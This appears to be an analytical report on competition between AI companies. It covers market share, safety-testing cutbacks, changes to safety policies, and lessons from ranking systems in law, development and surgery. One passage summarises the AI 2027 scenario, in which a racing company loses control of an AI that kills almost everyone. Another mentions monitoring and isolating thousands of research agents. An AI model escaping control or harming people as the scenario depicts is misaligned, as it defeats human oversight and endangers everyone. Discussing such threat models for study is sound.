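On 16 April 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 moved Anthropic to the top of Artificial Analysis' index. A day later, Anthropic launched Claude Design, a tool for making designs, and shares in companies such as Figma and Adobe fell by 2% to 4%, according to DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April*. Investors in those companies had more reason to worry about a product that could replace Figma's or Adobe's software than about a new leader in an index.

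### Whether customers follow the ranking

The best data on customers come from OpenRouter, the service where companies can easily switch between models. A study that Taboga cites found that closed models handled about 80% of the text processed there between May and September 2025. Closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens (pieces of words), while open models cost $0.23 and performed about 90% as well.

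Customers were therefore willing to pay a high price. They may have been paying for the last 10% of performance, for reliability or legal guarantees, or to avoid the cost of changing their software.

They later changed their behaviour. The table shows Taboga's estimates of weekly use, in trillions of tokens.

| Week beginning | All models | Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | Their share |
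|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 64% |
| 19 January 2026 | 7.49 | 4.61 | 62% |
| 20 July 2026 | 58.00 | 13.19 | 23% |

The share of these four companies fell by almost two-thirds in the first half of 2026, although Google or Anthropic ranked first on Arena at the end of each month. Customers probably cared more about price than rank. The start-up Lindy, for example, reportedly moved all its work from Claude to DeepSeek and saved several million dollars.

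Capability still matters to customers. Björkegren cites a study by Demirer and co-authors that found that open models' market share in one marketplace varies with both their price and their relative capability. When Moonshot released K3, demand was so high that the company had to temporarily stop accepting new subscriptions. Neither example separates the effect of a better model from that of a better published score.

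OpenRouter's customers are also unusual because they chose a service that makes switching easy. They probably respond faster to price and quality than a bank that has spent a year approving one supplier. If even they do not simply follow the rankings, such a bank is less likely to do so.

The four companies' closed models lost market share, but they processed nearly 40 times as much text in July 2026 as in January 2025. This matters for the AI race because a manager who looked only at market share would have seen a crisis despite that growth.

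### *AI 2027* and the charge of spurring the race

Some published forecasts are written as stories about who will lead and when. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research in 2027, with a Chinese rival, DeepCent, a few months behind. The scenario has two endings. In one, the Americans keep racing and lose control of their AI, which kills almost everyone. In the other, they slow down enough to make their AI safe and still stay ahead of China.

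Critics charge that such a story can help cause the race it describes. In the terms of the race models, it depicts a highly decisive contest, because a lead of a few months determines who controls the future. It also depicts the gap between competitors as small. In Armstrong's model, a leader who believes both of these things has a strong reason to cut safety.

The authors answer that they were trying to predict what would happen, not recommending it, and that they don't think people should aim for even the happier ending. Their scenario also gives readers a reason to slow down, since racing leads to extinction in it. In Roussel and colleagues' model, governments that expect a bad enough catastrophe pause out of self-interest. The scenario could therefore push readers toward racing or toward slowing down, depending on whether they focus more on the rival or on the disaster.

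US Vice President JD Vance said in a May 2025 interview that he had read *AI 2027*. Asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too. His answer fits the critics' fear. But he had already told a summit in Paris that February, two months before *AI 2027* came out, that worrying about safety would not win the AI future, so the scenario may have reinforced his view of the race but did not create it.

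The date in the title may have had its own effect, because readers who remember only the title could treat 2027 as a deadline, even though several authors thought the most likely date was later.

### What a self-fulfilling forecast would predict

If publishing forecasts moved AI progress closer to what they predicted, they should have turned out fairly accurate. In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He found that superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred, and that AI experts had also expected too little. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the companies reached $100 billion in July.

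These results are hard to reconcile with the simple kind of self-fulfilment, in which a forecast pulls progress towards itself. A forecast that turns out too low cannot have sped up progress in this way. Suppose progress would have reached 60 on some scale without a forecast, and publishing a forecast of 40 moves it halfway towards the forecast, to 50. The result is still higher than the forecast, as it was in most of Todd's cases, but the forecast has slowed progress down.

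The forecast could also have affected progress by raising investors' expectations. If investors had expected progress of only 20 before they read the forecast of 40, they might have invested more and raised the result from 50 to 60. The forecast would then have missed by 20 instead of 10 because investors acted on it. Todd's scores cannot rule this out. To test it, a researcher would need to know what investors believed before they saw the forecast and whether they then changed their plans.

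The heads of AI companies were the exception, as their forecasts were slightly too optimistic. Their forecasts could more plausibly be self-fulfilling, because they can direct money and staff towards a target they have announced. They also know more than outsiders about their unreleased models, which would make their forecasts more accurate even if nobody acted on them. Researchers could tell these explanations apart by comparing company heads' forecasts of their own products with their forecasts of things they know about but cannot control, such as the supply of electricity. If announcing a target helps bring it about, they should do especially well on their own products.

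### National standings and the case for spending

Politicians and companies also use company rankings to make arguments about countries. On the day of Nvidia's record loss, President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. In March 2025, OpenAI told the government that DeepSeek showed that America's lead was narrow and shrinking. The same submission asked for lighter regulation and help building data centres and power supplies. OpenAI had wanted these things before R1 existed, and DeepSeek's standing gave it another argument for them.

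The same news can support different policies. Days after the fall in chip shares, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that DeepSeek's progress made American controls on chip exports to China more important. An opponent of the controls could reply that DeepSeek had succeeded despite them. An official who sees a narrow gap between the two countries still has to decide whether to spend more, restrict exports or negotiate.

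The size of the gap also depends on what people measure. By score, K3 was close to the best American models in July 2026. But it was the slowest of the six leading models that Taboga compared, producing about 33 tokens a second, while Claude Fable 5 produced 73. Moonshot also lacked the capacity to serve new subscribers, which suggests that China was further behind in computing power than in the quality of its best model. A newspaper can therefore give its readers reason to fear that China has caught up or reason to relax, depending on whether it reports only the scores or only the computing power.

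K3 came from a Chinese company and was one of the best models in the world, but investors do not seem to have treated it as a victory for one country over another. Futures contracts linked to the value of Anthropic and OpenAI, neither of which had yet sold shares to the public, fell by 1.8% and 5.0%. Zhipu and MiniMax, two other Chinese AI companies, had much larger losses. The futures figures are rough because the contracts trade thinly on cryptocurrency exchanges.

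## Company records: decisions made after a rival moved ahead

Investors and customers can reward the company they think is ahead, but managers at rival companies decide how long to test their own models and when to release them. The public learns about some of these decisions from leaked memos, company statements, safety policies and outside reviews. In each case, it matters what the managers knew about a rival, how they learned it, what they changed, and whether safety work suffered.

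### OpenAI's "code red"

On 1 December 2025, less than two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to employees, which soon leaked. He said it was a critical time for ChatGPT and wanted the service to become faster, more reliable and easier to personalise, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) cites a person familiar with the memo as saying that it called for a "surge".

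OpenAI put off other projects to improve its chatbot sooner. PPC Land's *OpenAI delays advertising to combat Google's AI competition* lists advertising, agents for health and shopping, and a personal assistant called Pulse. OpenAI was counting on advertising as one of its main sources of revenue as it tried to break even by 2030 (Fortune, 2025), so the delay also postponed income.

OpenAI's managers could see from public information that Gemini 3 had beaten their models on benchmark tests and that Google's shares had risen. They also had private results from internal evaluations, in which Altman said a reasoning model due the following week was ahead of Gemini 3, according to iphonewalle's *Sam Altman Declares 'Code Red' for ChatGPT, Delays OpenAI Advertising Plans* (2025).

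He raised the alarm even though he believed OpenAI would soon have the better model, which suggests that he was at least as worried about losing users as about falling behind technically. OpenAI was unprofitable and relied on its user numbers to attract investment, so it had reason to care what the public thought of Gemini 3, whatever its own tests showed. Public signals of standing could therefore have added to the pressure.

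Google already held first place on Arena's text table before Gemini 3, so that ranking alone was not enough to trigger the memo. Companies also reacted to one another before Arena existed. Three years before the memo, Google declared its own "code red" over ChatGPT, a rival's popular product (Fortune, 2025).

The code red is good evidence of race dynamics. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told a conference the next week that a large part of it was pushing to improve the models faster, and that he promised a series of releases. The press reports describe delays to advertising and agents but no cuts to safety tests, so the code red is not evidence of corner-cutting. Safety staff may have had less time for each new release, but an outsider could not learn that from a memo about ChatGPT's speed and reliability.

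### Shorter tests and a late model card

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had recently given staff and other groups only days to assess its models. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that safety testing had also become less thorough and had fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), published by Investing.com. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* reported that some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, and that one current tester called this "reckless".

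Going from six months to one week cuts testing time by about 96%, but the amount of testing may have fallen by less. Automated tests can do in hours what once took people weeks. OpenAI's updated safety framework, published four days after the report, included such tests, backed up by more detailed reviews. However, automation does not easily explain why testers had fewer resources or why people involved thought the results were worse.

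OpenAI's models may not have been dangerous enough at the time for the shorter tests to do much harm. OpenAI wrote in its *Preparedness Framework* that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. But it based this judgement on its own evaluations, so anyone who doubted that they were thorough had reason to doubt the judgement too. OpenAI also expected much more capable systems soon.

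City AM linked the shorter tests to OpenAI's efforts to stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI. This fits Armstrong's race model, in which a leader takes fewer precautions when it sees a close rival. OpenAI had a comfortable lead when it tested GPT-4, and had lost most of it by 2025. But GPT-4 may also have needed more testing time because it was a larger advance on its predecessor. The reports also did not connect the change with any particular ranking or rival release.

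Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, and the model immediately ranked first in Arena's table. Google did not publish a *model card*, a document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests, until 16 April. In 2023 it had told the American government that it would publish such reports for significant new public models. A Google manager told TechCrunch in early April that the release was experimental, that the company had tested the model for safety, and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available.

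Google therefore had three weeks of publicity for ranking first before outsiders could read about its safety tests. Whether this was corner-cutting depends on why the model card was late. Google may not have wanted to wait for paperwork during a close race, or it may have fallen behind because it releases models often, regardless of competition. No public document shows which explanation is right. The delay also doesn't show that Google ran fewer tests, because it may only have been slow to write them up.

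### A rumour about two famous problems

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes in unusual detail how the company once reacted to a rival. In 2000, the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for a solution to each of seven mathematical problems, called the Millennium Prize Problems. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's researchers heard rumours that two of them had been solved. That day they began trying a powerful unreleased model on all the open Millennium problems and a few others.

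The model ran as thousands of cooperating agents. They first solved an easier problem about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity. OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, the version with viscosity. A group of about 10,000 agents found a solution on 5 September, roughly 88 hours after the effort began.

The rumour was wrong. OpenAI later realised that it was about Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee, and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University. They had solved a different version of the Euler problem, which is not a Millennium problem. Some versions of the rumour credited Anthropic, although the two worked together privately.

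The episode is a useful test of whether beliefs about standing matter, because OpenAI was responding to a larger achievement that had not happened. Alpöge and Buckmaster's real progress therefore cannot fully explain the timing. The missile gap was a similar case, though OpenAI responded within a day.

But OpenAI also said it made the effort because the new model it had been training since 28 August had suddenly improved. A company with such a model would probably have tried it on famous problems before long, so the rumour may have brought the work forward by only days or weeks. The rumour may also have encouraged OpenAI by suggesting that AI could now solve such problems, not only that a rival was ahead.

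OpenAI wrote that it kept the same strict safeguards throughout, including monitoring and isolating the agents. During the effort, it switched the agents to a version of the model that had received more training. In its account, OpenAI does not say whether anyone tested that version for safety first.

The competition clearly made Buckmaster and Alpöge less careful, though only about presentation. Willison (2026) described their paper as hastily published. Buckmaster said the pair would have preferred to spend weeks making the proofs readable, and blamed outside pressure. A hard-to-read proof endangers nobody, but people fear that the same pressure could shorten safety tests.

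Rivalry also made it harder to share credit. OpenAI wrote that it had offered to publish at the same time as the two men and to recognise their priority. According to Willison, OpenAI also offered to let Buckmaster write a paper about OpenAI's result, but would not accept Alpöge as a co-author because he worked for a competitor.

No public ranking was involved. A company that reacts so quickly to gossip would probably still race if every leaderboard shut down. Gossip may even be worse than a leaderboard, since OpenAI might have felt less urgency if it had known exactly what Alpöge and Buckmaster had proved.

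### Promises that depend on rivals

Some companies' safety policies explain in advance how a rival's behaviour could change their own. OpenAI added such a clause to its framework in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company "may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". It set four conditions:

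- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have really changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must still keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* noted that the change came shortly after the reports of shorter testing. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the framework was still the foundation of how it managed the most serious risks. The company does not appear to have announced using the clause.

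The argument for such a clause is that one company's safeguards do less good when people can get the same help elsewhere. For example, if ChatGPT refuses to help an attacker, the attacker could go to a rival's model that refuses nothing. OpenAI's refusals would then prevent fewer attacks, but they would still prevent some, because not every attacker would find the other model or know how to use it.

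The least careful company could lower other companies' standards. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, OpenAI is at 8, and a rival releases a dangerous model with safeguards at 3. If OpenAI judged that its own cuts would add little to the overall risk, the clause would allow it to drop to just above 3. Other companies with similar clauses could do the same, and their safeguards would then be weak even though they were still stronger than the rival's.

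Capability leaderboards matter only indirectly here. They might show that a rival's model is powerful enough to be dangerous, but OpenAI would also need to know how well the rival had protected it. Companies can also weaken their policies for other reasons. In the same update, OpenAI stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, as Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*.

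Anthropic's policy depends more directly on its standing. In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Eleven other companies later adopted similar frameworks. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

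Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation for its decision to drop its promise to pause dangerous AI development, Firstpost reported. In its new policy, Anthropic argued that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes both the policy and Kaplan.

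This is unusually direct evidence that competition can weaken a safety commitment, because Anthropic itself named competition as the cause. It is weaker evidence that anything became less safe, since the reports do not identify a model that Anthropic would have had to hold back under the old policy. Readers discussing *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong also disagreed about whether Anthropic had ever promised to pause if others did not. One pointed out that an earlier description of such commitments included delaying "if needed" and made no exception for cases where rivals kept racing.

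Anthropic's new safety policy no longer requires a pause if the company believes it does not lead its competitors, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, still has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors".

Managers who want to know whether their company leads might well look at a public ranking. When several companies score within a few points of one another, managers could find a ranking to support either answer. A company under pressure to release a model would then have a reason to prefer the ranking that placed it second.

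### Warnings and redactions

Companies also reveal their standing when they disclose risks. On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It restricted access to the model and started Project Glasswing to help defenders fix the flaws. According to Ding, Altman later called this "fear-based marketing" in an interview. Ding also models how a safety warning can lead a rival to speed up.

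Anthropic published benchmark results with the warning, so competitors did not have to infer its progress from the warning alone. Soon afterwards, OpenAI expanded a programme that gave trusted cybersecurity users access to its models. OpenAI had run the programme since February, so Anthropic's announcement might have prompted the expansion but not the programme itself. Ding concludes that public records cannot establish whether the announcement changed OpenAI's release schedule.

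Even if it did, the effect on safety is unclear. Wider access could have helped more defenders repair their software before attackers found the flaws, or it could have given more people a dangerous tool. Altman's remark shows that he saw the warning as a way to advertise a strong model, but not that he made his researchers work faster in response.

In November, Anthropic had to decide how much METR, an independent reviewer, could reveal from its study of whether AI was speeding up the company's research. After seeing extensive private data, METR's staff concluded that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, AP (2026) reported. But Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information before publication, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

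Anthropic said the redactions removed information "that could accelerate other AI developers", according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk. Competitors therefore learned that Anthropic was speeding up, which might motivate them to do the same, but they didn't learn the details that might have helped them.

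The redactions also protected Anthropic's business, so the reason Anthropic gave for them may not have been its only one. They made METR's conclusion hard for others to check. Much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it, so another expert might have read it differently.

METR at least saw the evidence, much as defenders in Ding's model receive details through a confidential channel. It could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. This arrangement gives the public less information than full publication would, but it also helps competitors less. A leaderboard can't limit what competitors learn in this way, because everyone sees the same score.

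### A leader that slowed down

Competition for rank does not always override caution, even at a company with close rivals. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had chosen to postpone *pretraining* its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

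*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's explanation that Anthropic wanted time to protect the new model from theft and improve its *alignment*, or how closely its behavior matches what its developers want. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies were rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would lose almost half of it in six weeks.

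Anthropic also announced that, as an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advanced the frontier before using it for research on more capable ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). This would slow the use of each model to help build the next. Amodei added that the company would postpone pretraining further if necessary.

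The six-week delay may do little to slow the technology. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, estimated its effect using the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) puts the median delay to dangerous capabilities at two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland thought the model slightly underestimated the effect.

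The main reason is that Anthropic did not stop its other research, so its staff can keep improving methods and tools while pretraining waits and may recover much of the lost time. Lifland expected the 14-day wait to have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research. In that case, his model projected a delay of about two weeks in the full automation of AI research and about four weeks in the automation of nearly all white-collar work. With a 60-to-90-day wait, which Amodei has proposed for legislation, the projected delays grew to about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively.

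These figures are estimates from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty, and they don't measure whether Anthropic cut corners. A company can use six weeks to do better safety work even if the technology as a whole arrives only two days later. The delayed model's safety depends more on how Anthropic uses the time than on how far the delay moves a forecast.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up much. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the public statement as cover for racing ahead, someone inside would probably expose it. The company had sold shares to the public 11 days before the announcement, and a listed company can face lawsuits if it misleads its investors. That risk makes an outright lie less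 likely, but it would not stop Anthropic from describing a convenient pause favorably.

Being first may have made the delay easier, as Armstrong's model would suggest. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a lead has a different benefit, which is that it gives a company more power to pull its competitors towards safer practices. But he admitted that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

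Amodei's example of safer competition concerns recruitment. When people joined Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asked them to give that reason to the companies they had turned down. He wrote that once a few had done so, those companies almost always became much more interested in the practice. This is a first-hand claim about how companies respond to information, but Amodei did not name the practices or the companies, so nobody else can check it.

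In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) replied that Anthropic encourages its rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that those practices are still far from good enough. He also pointed out that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic have a reason to praise whatever it values, which could mislead the companies they turn down. Amodei thinks a company can have a good influence without being first, though a smaller one. If so, staying slightly behind might give Anthropic some of the benefit while putting less pressure on its rivals.

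On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei published his first essay calling for a slowdown that September.

The letter is evidence that many people close to the work wanted more control over its speed. They appealed to the government, which suggests they did not expect any company to solve the problem alone. But people content with the pace have little reason to sign such a letter, so it cannot show how common these worries are. It also records a request rather than a decision, and does not show that fear of falling in the rankings had led a manager to skip a test.

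### What leaks and company statements leave out

A tester who thinks a safety testing schedule is reckless may call a reporter, but a tester who had as much time as planned has little reason to. Public reports may therefore make corner-cutting look more common than it is. They could also miss many cases, since employees may stay silent out of loyalty or fear for their jobs.

City AM, Investing.com and Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) all reported that OpenAI had shortened its tests, but they relied on the Financial Times, so they are not independent evidence. The Financial Times had eight sources, which is much better than one, though they may have worked on the same few models or shared the same frustrations.

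Companies' own accounts have the opposite bias, and outside reviewers sometimes disagree with them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models had been low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Without METR's access to private data, the public would have had only Anthropic's assessment.

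A company may also cite competition as its reason because shifting some of the blame to rivals sounds better than admitting it wanted more revenue. Conversely, a manager embarrassed by a fall in Arena's ranking would probably rather talk about serving customers. Statements about motives are therefore weaker evidence than records of what changed and when.

Even a complete record would not show what a company would have done without its rival. OpenAI might have shortened its tests because it was releasing more models, and Anthropic might have delayed its next model regardless of its rank. Comparing the testing of GPT-4 with that of a model tested two years later does not separate the effect of competition from everything else that changed in those years.

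Dated plans would allow a better comparison. Suppose a company schedules eight weeks of safety tests, a rival releases a stronger model, and the company cuts the schedule to five weeks a few days later. The original plan gives a reasonable estimate of what the company would have done without the rival's release.

AI companies rarely publish their planned schedules. Outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees could record them, and Anthropic has begun to work with some such evaluators. The evaluators would need to see the original schedule before the rival's release, because a company that has already changed its schedule can claim it always intended the new one.

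## What published ratings did in other fields

Law schools, governments, surgeons, restaurants and carmakers have all been publicly rated, some for decades. Researchers can compare a school's results in years when it ranked higher with its results in years when it ranked lower, or hospitals in states that publish ratings with hospitals in states that do not. These comparisons separate the effect of publication from the effect of quality better than AI companies' records do. Some also show what happened to things the ratings left out.

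### Law schools

U.S. News & World Report has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder made these rankings the standard example of reactivity, the tendency of people to change their behaviour when they are measured. They conducted 135 interviews with deans and other staff at more than 50 schools. Interviewees described schools that moved money towards whatever the ranking formula counted. Schools spent more on marketing and gave more scholarships for high test scores and fewer for financial need. Careers offices shifted from counselling students to raising the employment figure.

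Sauder and Lancaster (2006), in *Do Rankings Matter?*, measured how rankings affected admissions from 1996 to 2003. They compared each school's admissions figures across years, so lasting features such as its location could not explain the results. Within the top 50, each place a school gained brought it nearly 19 more applications. The share of admitted students who enrolled rose by 0.18 percentage points, and the share of applicants the school accepted fell by about 0.2 points.

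A school that really improved might both rise in the ranking and attract more applicants, and this method would credit the ranking for the extra applicants. But real improvement can hardly explain how often ranks changed. About 68% of the top 50 changed rank each year, mostly because their scores were so close that tiny, random differences reordered them.

The University of Wisconsin fell from 23rd to 43rd in 1997, and the next year it received 379 fewer applications. At 19 applications per place, the predicted loss from a 20-place fall is 380. The match is partly luck, because applications to all the top schools were falling by an average of 9%. That decline alone would account for about 170 of Wisconsin's lost applications, leaving about 210 that could be due to its new rank.

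Sauder and Lancaster also argue that the rankings are partly self-fulfilling. A school that rises attracts more applicants with high scores on the law school admission test, which helps it rise again. But they estimate that this effect is small. A rise of ten places adds 1.3 percentage points to the share of high-scoring applicants, which improves the school's next rank by only about two-thirds of a place.

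The loop may be stronger where money is involved. One dean described trustees asking, "Hey, you're dropping; why should we give you more money?" This is one person's account, but an AI company's board might apply similar pressure after the company falls on a leaderboard.

Schools also found ways to improve their statistics without becoming better schools. Some encouraged weak candidates to apply so that they could reject them and look more selective. Others gave their own unemployed graduates temporary jobs to raise the employment rate. In 2003, 178 of 186 deans signed a letter criticising the rankings, but a dean who ignored the rankings risked losing students to schools that did not.

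Later work suggests that the rankings influence some audiences much more than others. Stake and Alexeev's *Who Responds to U.S. News & World Report's Law School Rankings?* found that the rankings affected applicants and the academics and lawyers whose opinions count towards the next ranking. It found no evidence that employers changed whom they hired or what they paid. Employers can interview graduates and see their work, so they may need the ranking less.

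Another study, quoted in Credit Slips' *Law School Rankings* (2022), ranked schools by where admitted students chose to go. Below the very top, it could not rule out that students liked schools adjacent in its ranking equally. That is compatible with Sauder and Lancaster's result, since an effect of 0.18 points per place is far too small to detect by comparing two adjacent schools.

According to Above the Law's *Students Just Don't Care About U.S. News Law School Rankings Anymore* (2024), U.S. News changed its method to produce more movement, because a ranking that barely changes is less newsworthy. Yale and many other schools eventually stopped giving it data. Companies that rank AI models also benefit from frequent changes at the top, but an AI company cannot easily keep a released model out of a ranking.

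### Countries

In 2006 the World Bank began ranking almost every country by how easy its laws made it to run a business. The bank had already published much of the underlying data for several years, so the change offers a rough test of what a ranking adds to the data. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) examined four measures of how hard it was to start a company in 134 countries.

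After allowing for the existing trend, the estimated effect of the ranking was a reduction of about 5% in the cost of starting a company and about 2% in the number of procedures. Both estimates narrowly miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the other two measures, waiting time and required capital, showed no clear break from the trend. The bank had introduced its ratings gradually, which makes a sudden effect hard to detect. It also ranked nearly everyone at once, so there was no unranked group for comparison.

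There is better evidence that governments cared about the ranking. Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, ordered that the country rise from 120th place in 2011 to 20th in 2018. More than 50 countries had committees that used the bank's indicators to plan reforms. From 2007 to 2014 these countries made 2.7 relevant reforms a year, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. This could be because governments that were already keen on reform set up the committees. But each reform also moved the countries with committees up by about 1.03 places, compared with 0.55 for other countries, which suggests that they picked reforms partly for their effect on the ranking.

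Doshi and colleagues also ran an experiment on 150 American investment professionals. All read the same four economic facts, based on India's, about an unnamed country. Some, chosen at random, were also told that the country ranked 30th, others that it ranked 130th, and the rest saw no rank. On a seven-point scale, those who saw 30th were 1.1 points more willing to recommend investing than those who saw 130th. Compared with seeing no rank, seeing 130th reduced willingness by about one point, while seeing 30th made no clear difference.

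Of these studies, this one comes closest to randomly assigning the public standing that investors see. It suggests that a bad rank deters investors more than a good one attracts them, so a company might work harder to avoid falling than to rise. The effect would probably be smaller in real life, since investors usually have far more than four other facts to consider.

A basic weakness of the ranking was that it mostly measured what the law would require of an imaginary firm that obeyed every rule. In practice, companies in some low-ranking countries got construction permits faster than companies in higher-ranking ones. According to *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues, 2021), an outside review for the bank, some governments changed minor technicalities that could raise their rank with little effort. Others pressured the local lawyers and accountants who supplied the data, as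 BusinessWorld also reported.

Some of the manipulation happened inside the World Bank. In October 2017 the finished report placed China 85th, seven places lower than the year before. China's score had improved, but the scores of countries ranked near it had improved more. The bank was then asking its members, including China, for more capital. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) reports that aides to the bank's president asked how to raise China's rank, and that staff considered adding Hong Kong's data to China's.

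Staff instead changed three items, which raised China's score by nearly one point and returned it to 78th place. Investigators from the law firm WilmerHale concluded that Kristalina Georgieva, then the bank's chief executive, had been directly involved in the effort. She strongly denied the findings, according to Reuters' *World Bank review finds ‘pattern of government interference’*. In 2019 staff altered Saudi Arabia's data to move it past Jordan on a list of the countries that had improved most. The World Bank (2021) ended the project in September 2021.

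Alfaro and colleagues had advised the World Bank to keep the Doing Business data but drop the overall ranking, because its weights were arbitrary and it invited interference. Dropping the ranking would also have removed much of the project's influence on governments. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators* emphasised how strongly such indicators motivate governments, especially when countries can be ranked. A ranking also makes cheating more rewarding when scores are close. China gained seven places from less than one point, and a lucky or well-tuned AI model can similarly gain several places on Arena from a small increase in score.

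Even honest reforms may not have helped businesses much. The bank cited research to support nine of its indicators, but only one of those papers examined whether countries did better after their scores improved. The others mostly showed that countries with better scores also did better in some other respect.

### Surgeons

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing patient death rates after heart bypass surgery for individual hospitals and surgeons. Supporters of these "report cards" expected them to help patients find good surgeons and to give bad ones a reason to improve. Sceptics feared that surgeons would turn away the sickest patients, according to NBER's *Health Care Report Cards May Fail Patients*.

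A surgeon can improve a published death rate just by choosing patients. Suppose 90 patients each have a 1% risk of dying in surgery and ten very sick ones each have a 15% risk. If the surgeon operates on all of them, 2.4 will die on average, a death rate of 2.4%. If the surgeon refuses the ten sickest, the published rate falls to 1%. But if those ten instead receive a weaker treatment that leaves them with a 25% risk of dying, average deaths among all 100 patients rise to 3.4.

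In *Is More Information Better?*, Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003) used national records from Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, to compare New York and Pennsylvania, which published report cards on bypass surgery, with other states. The study included patients who might have needed heart surgery, whether or not they received it. According to a summary from the University of Bristol, hospitals in the two states gave fewer bypass operations to severely ill patients and more often used less effective treatments that did not count towards the report cards.

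The report cards did improve the matching of patients with hospitals. But Dranove and colleagues found that, overall, treatment used more resources and health outcomes were worse, particularly for sicker patients. They concluded that the report cards had done more harm than good, at least in the short run.

Other evidence on the report cards was more favourable. New York reported that deaths after bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill patients were, fell by 41% from 1989 to 1992. Peterson and colleagues (1998) found that deaths among older bypass patients fell faster in New York than in the country as a whole, and found no sign that patients were losing access to surgery. However, figures on people who had the operation leave out people who were refused it. Adjusting for illness also works only if the formula includes everything a surgeon notices about a patient. Dranove and colleagues' design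 deals with both problems better, although New York and Pennsylvania may have differed from other states in ways unrelated to the report cards.

Healthcare Economist's *Do surgeons strategically select patients to improve scores* (2012) reviewed two studies and concluded that when report cards were public, surgeons and hospitals improved their care and also selected their patients. Publication itself seems to matter, because the incentive to do either is weaker when only the hospital sees the results. Patients also choose different hospitals once they can read the report cards, which changes who arrives for surgery and makes the evidence harder to interpret.

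### Restaurants and cars

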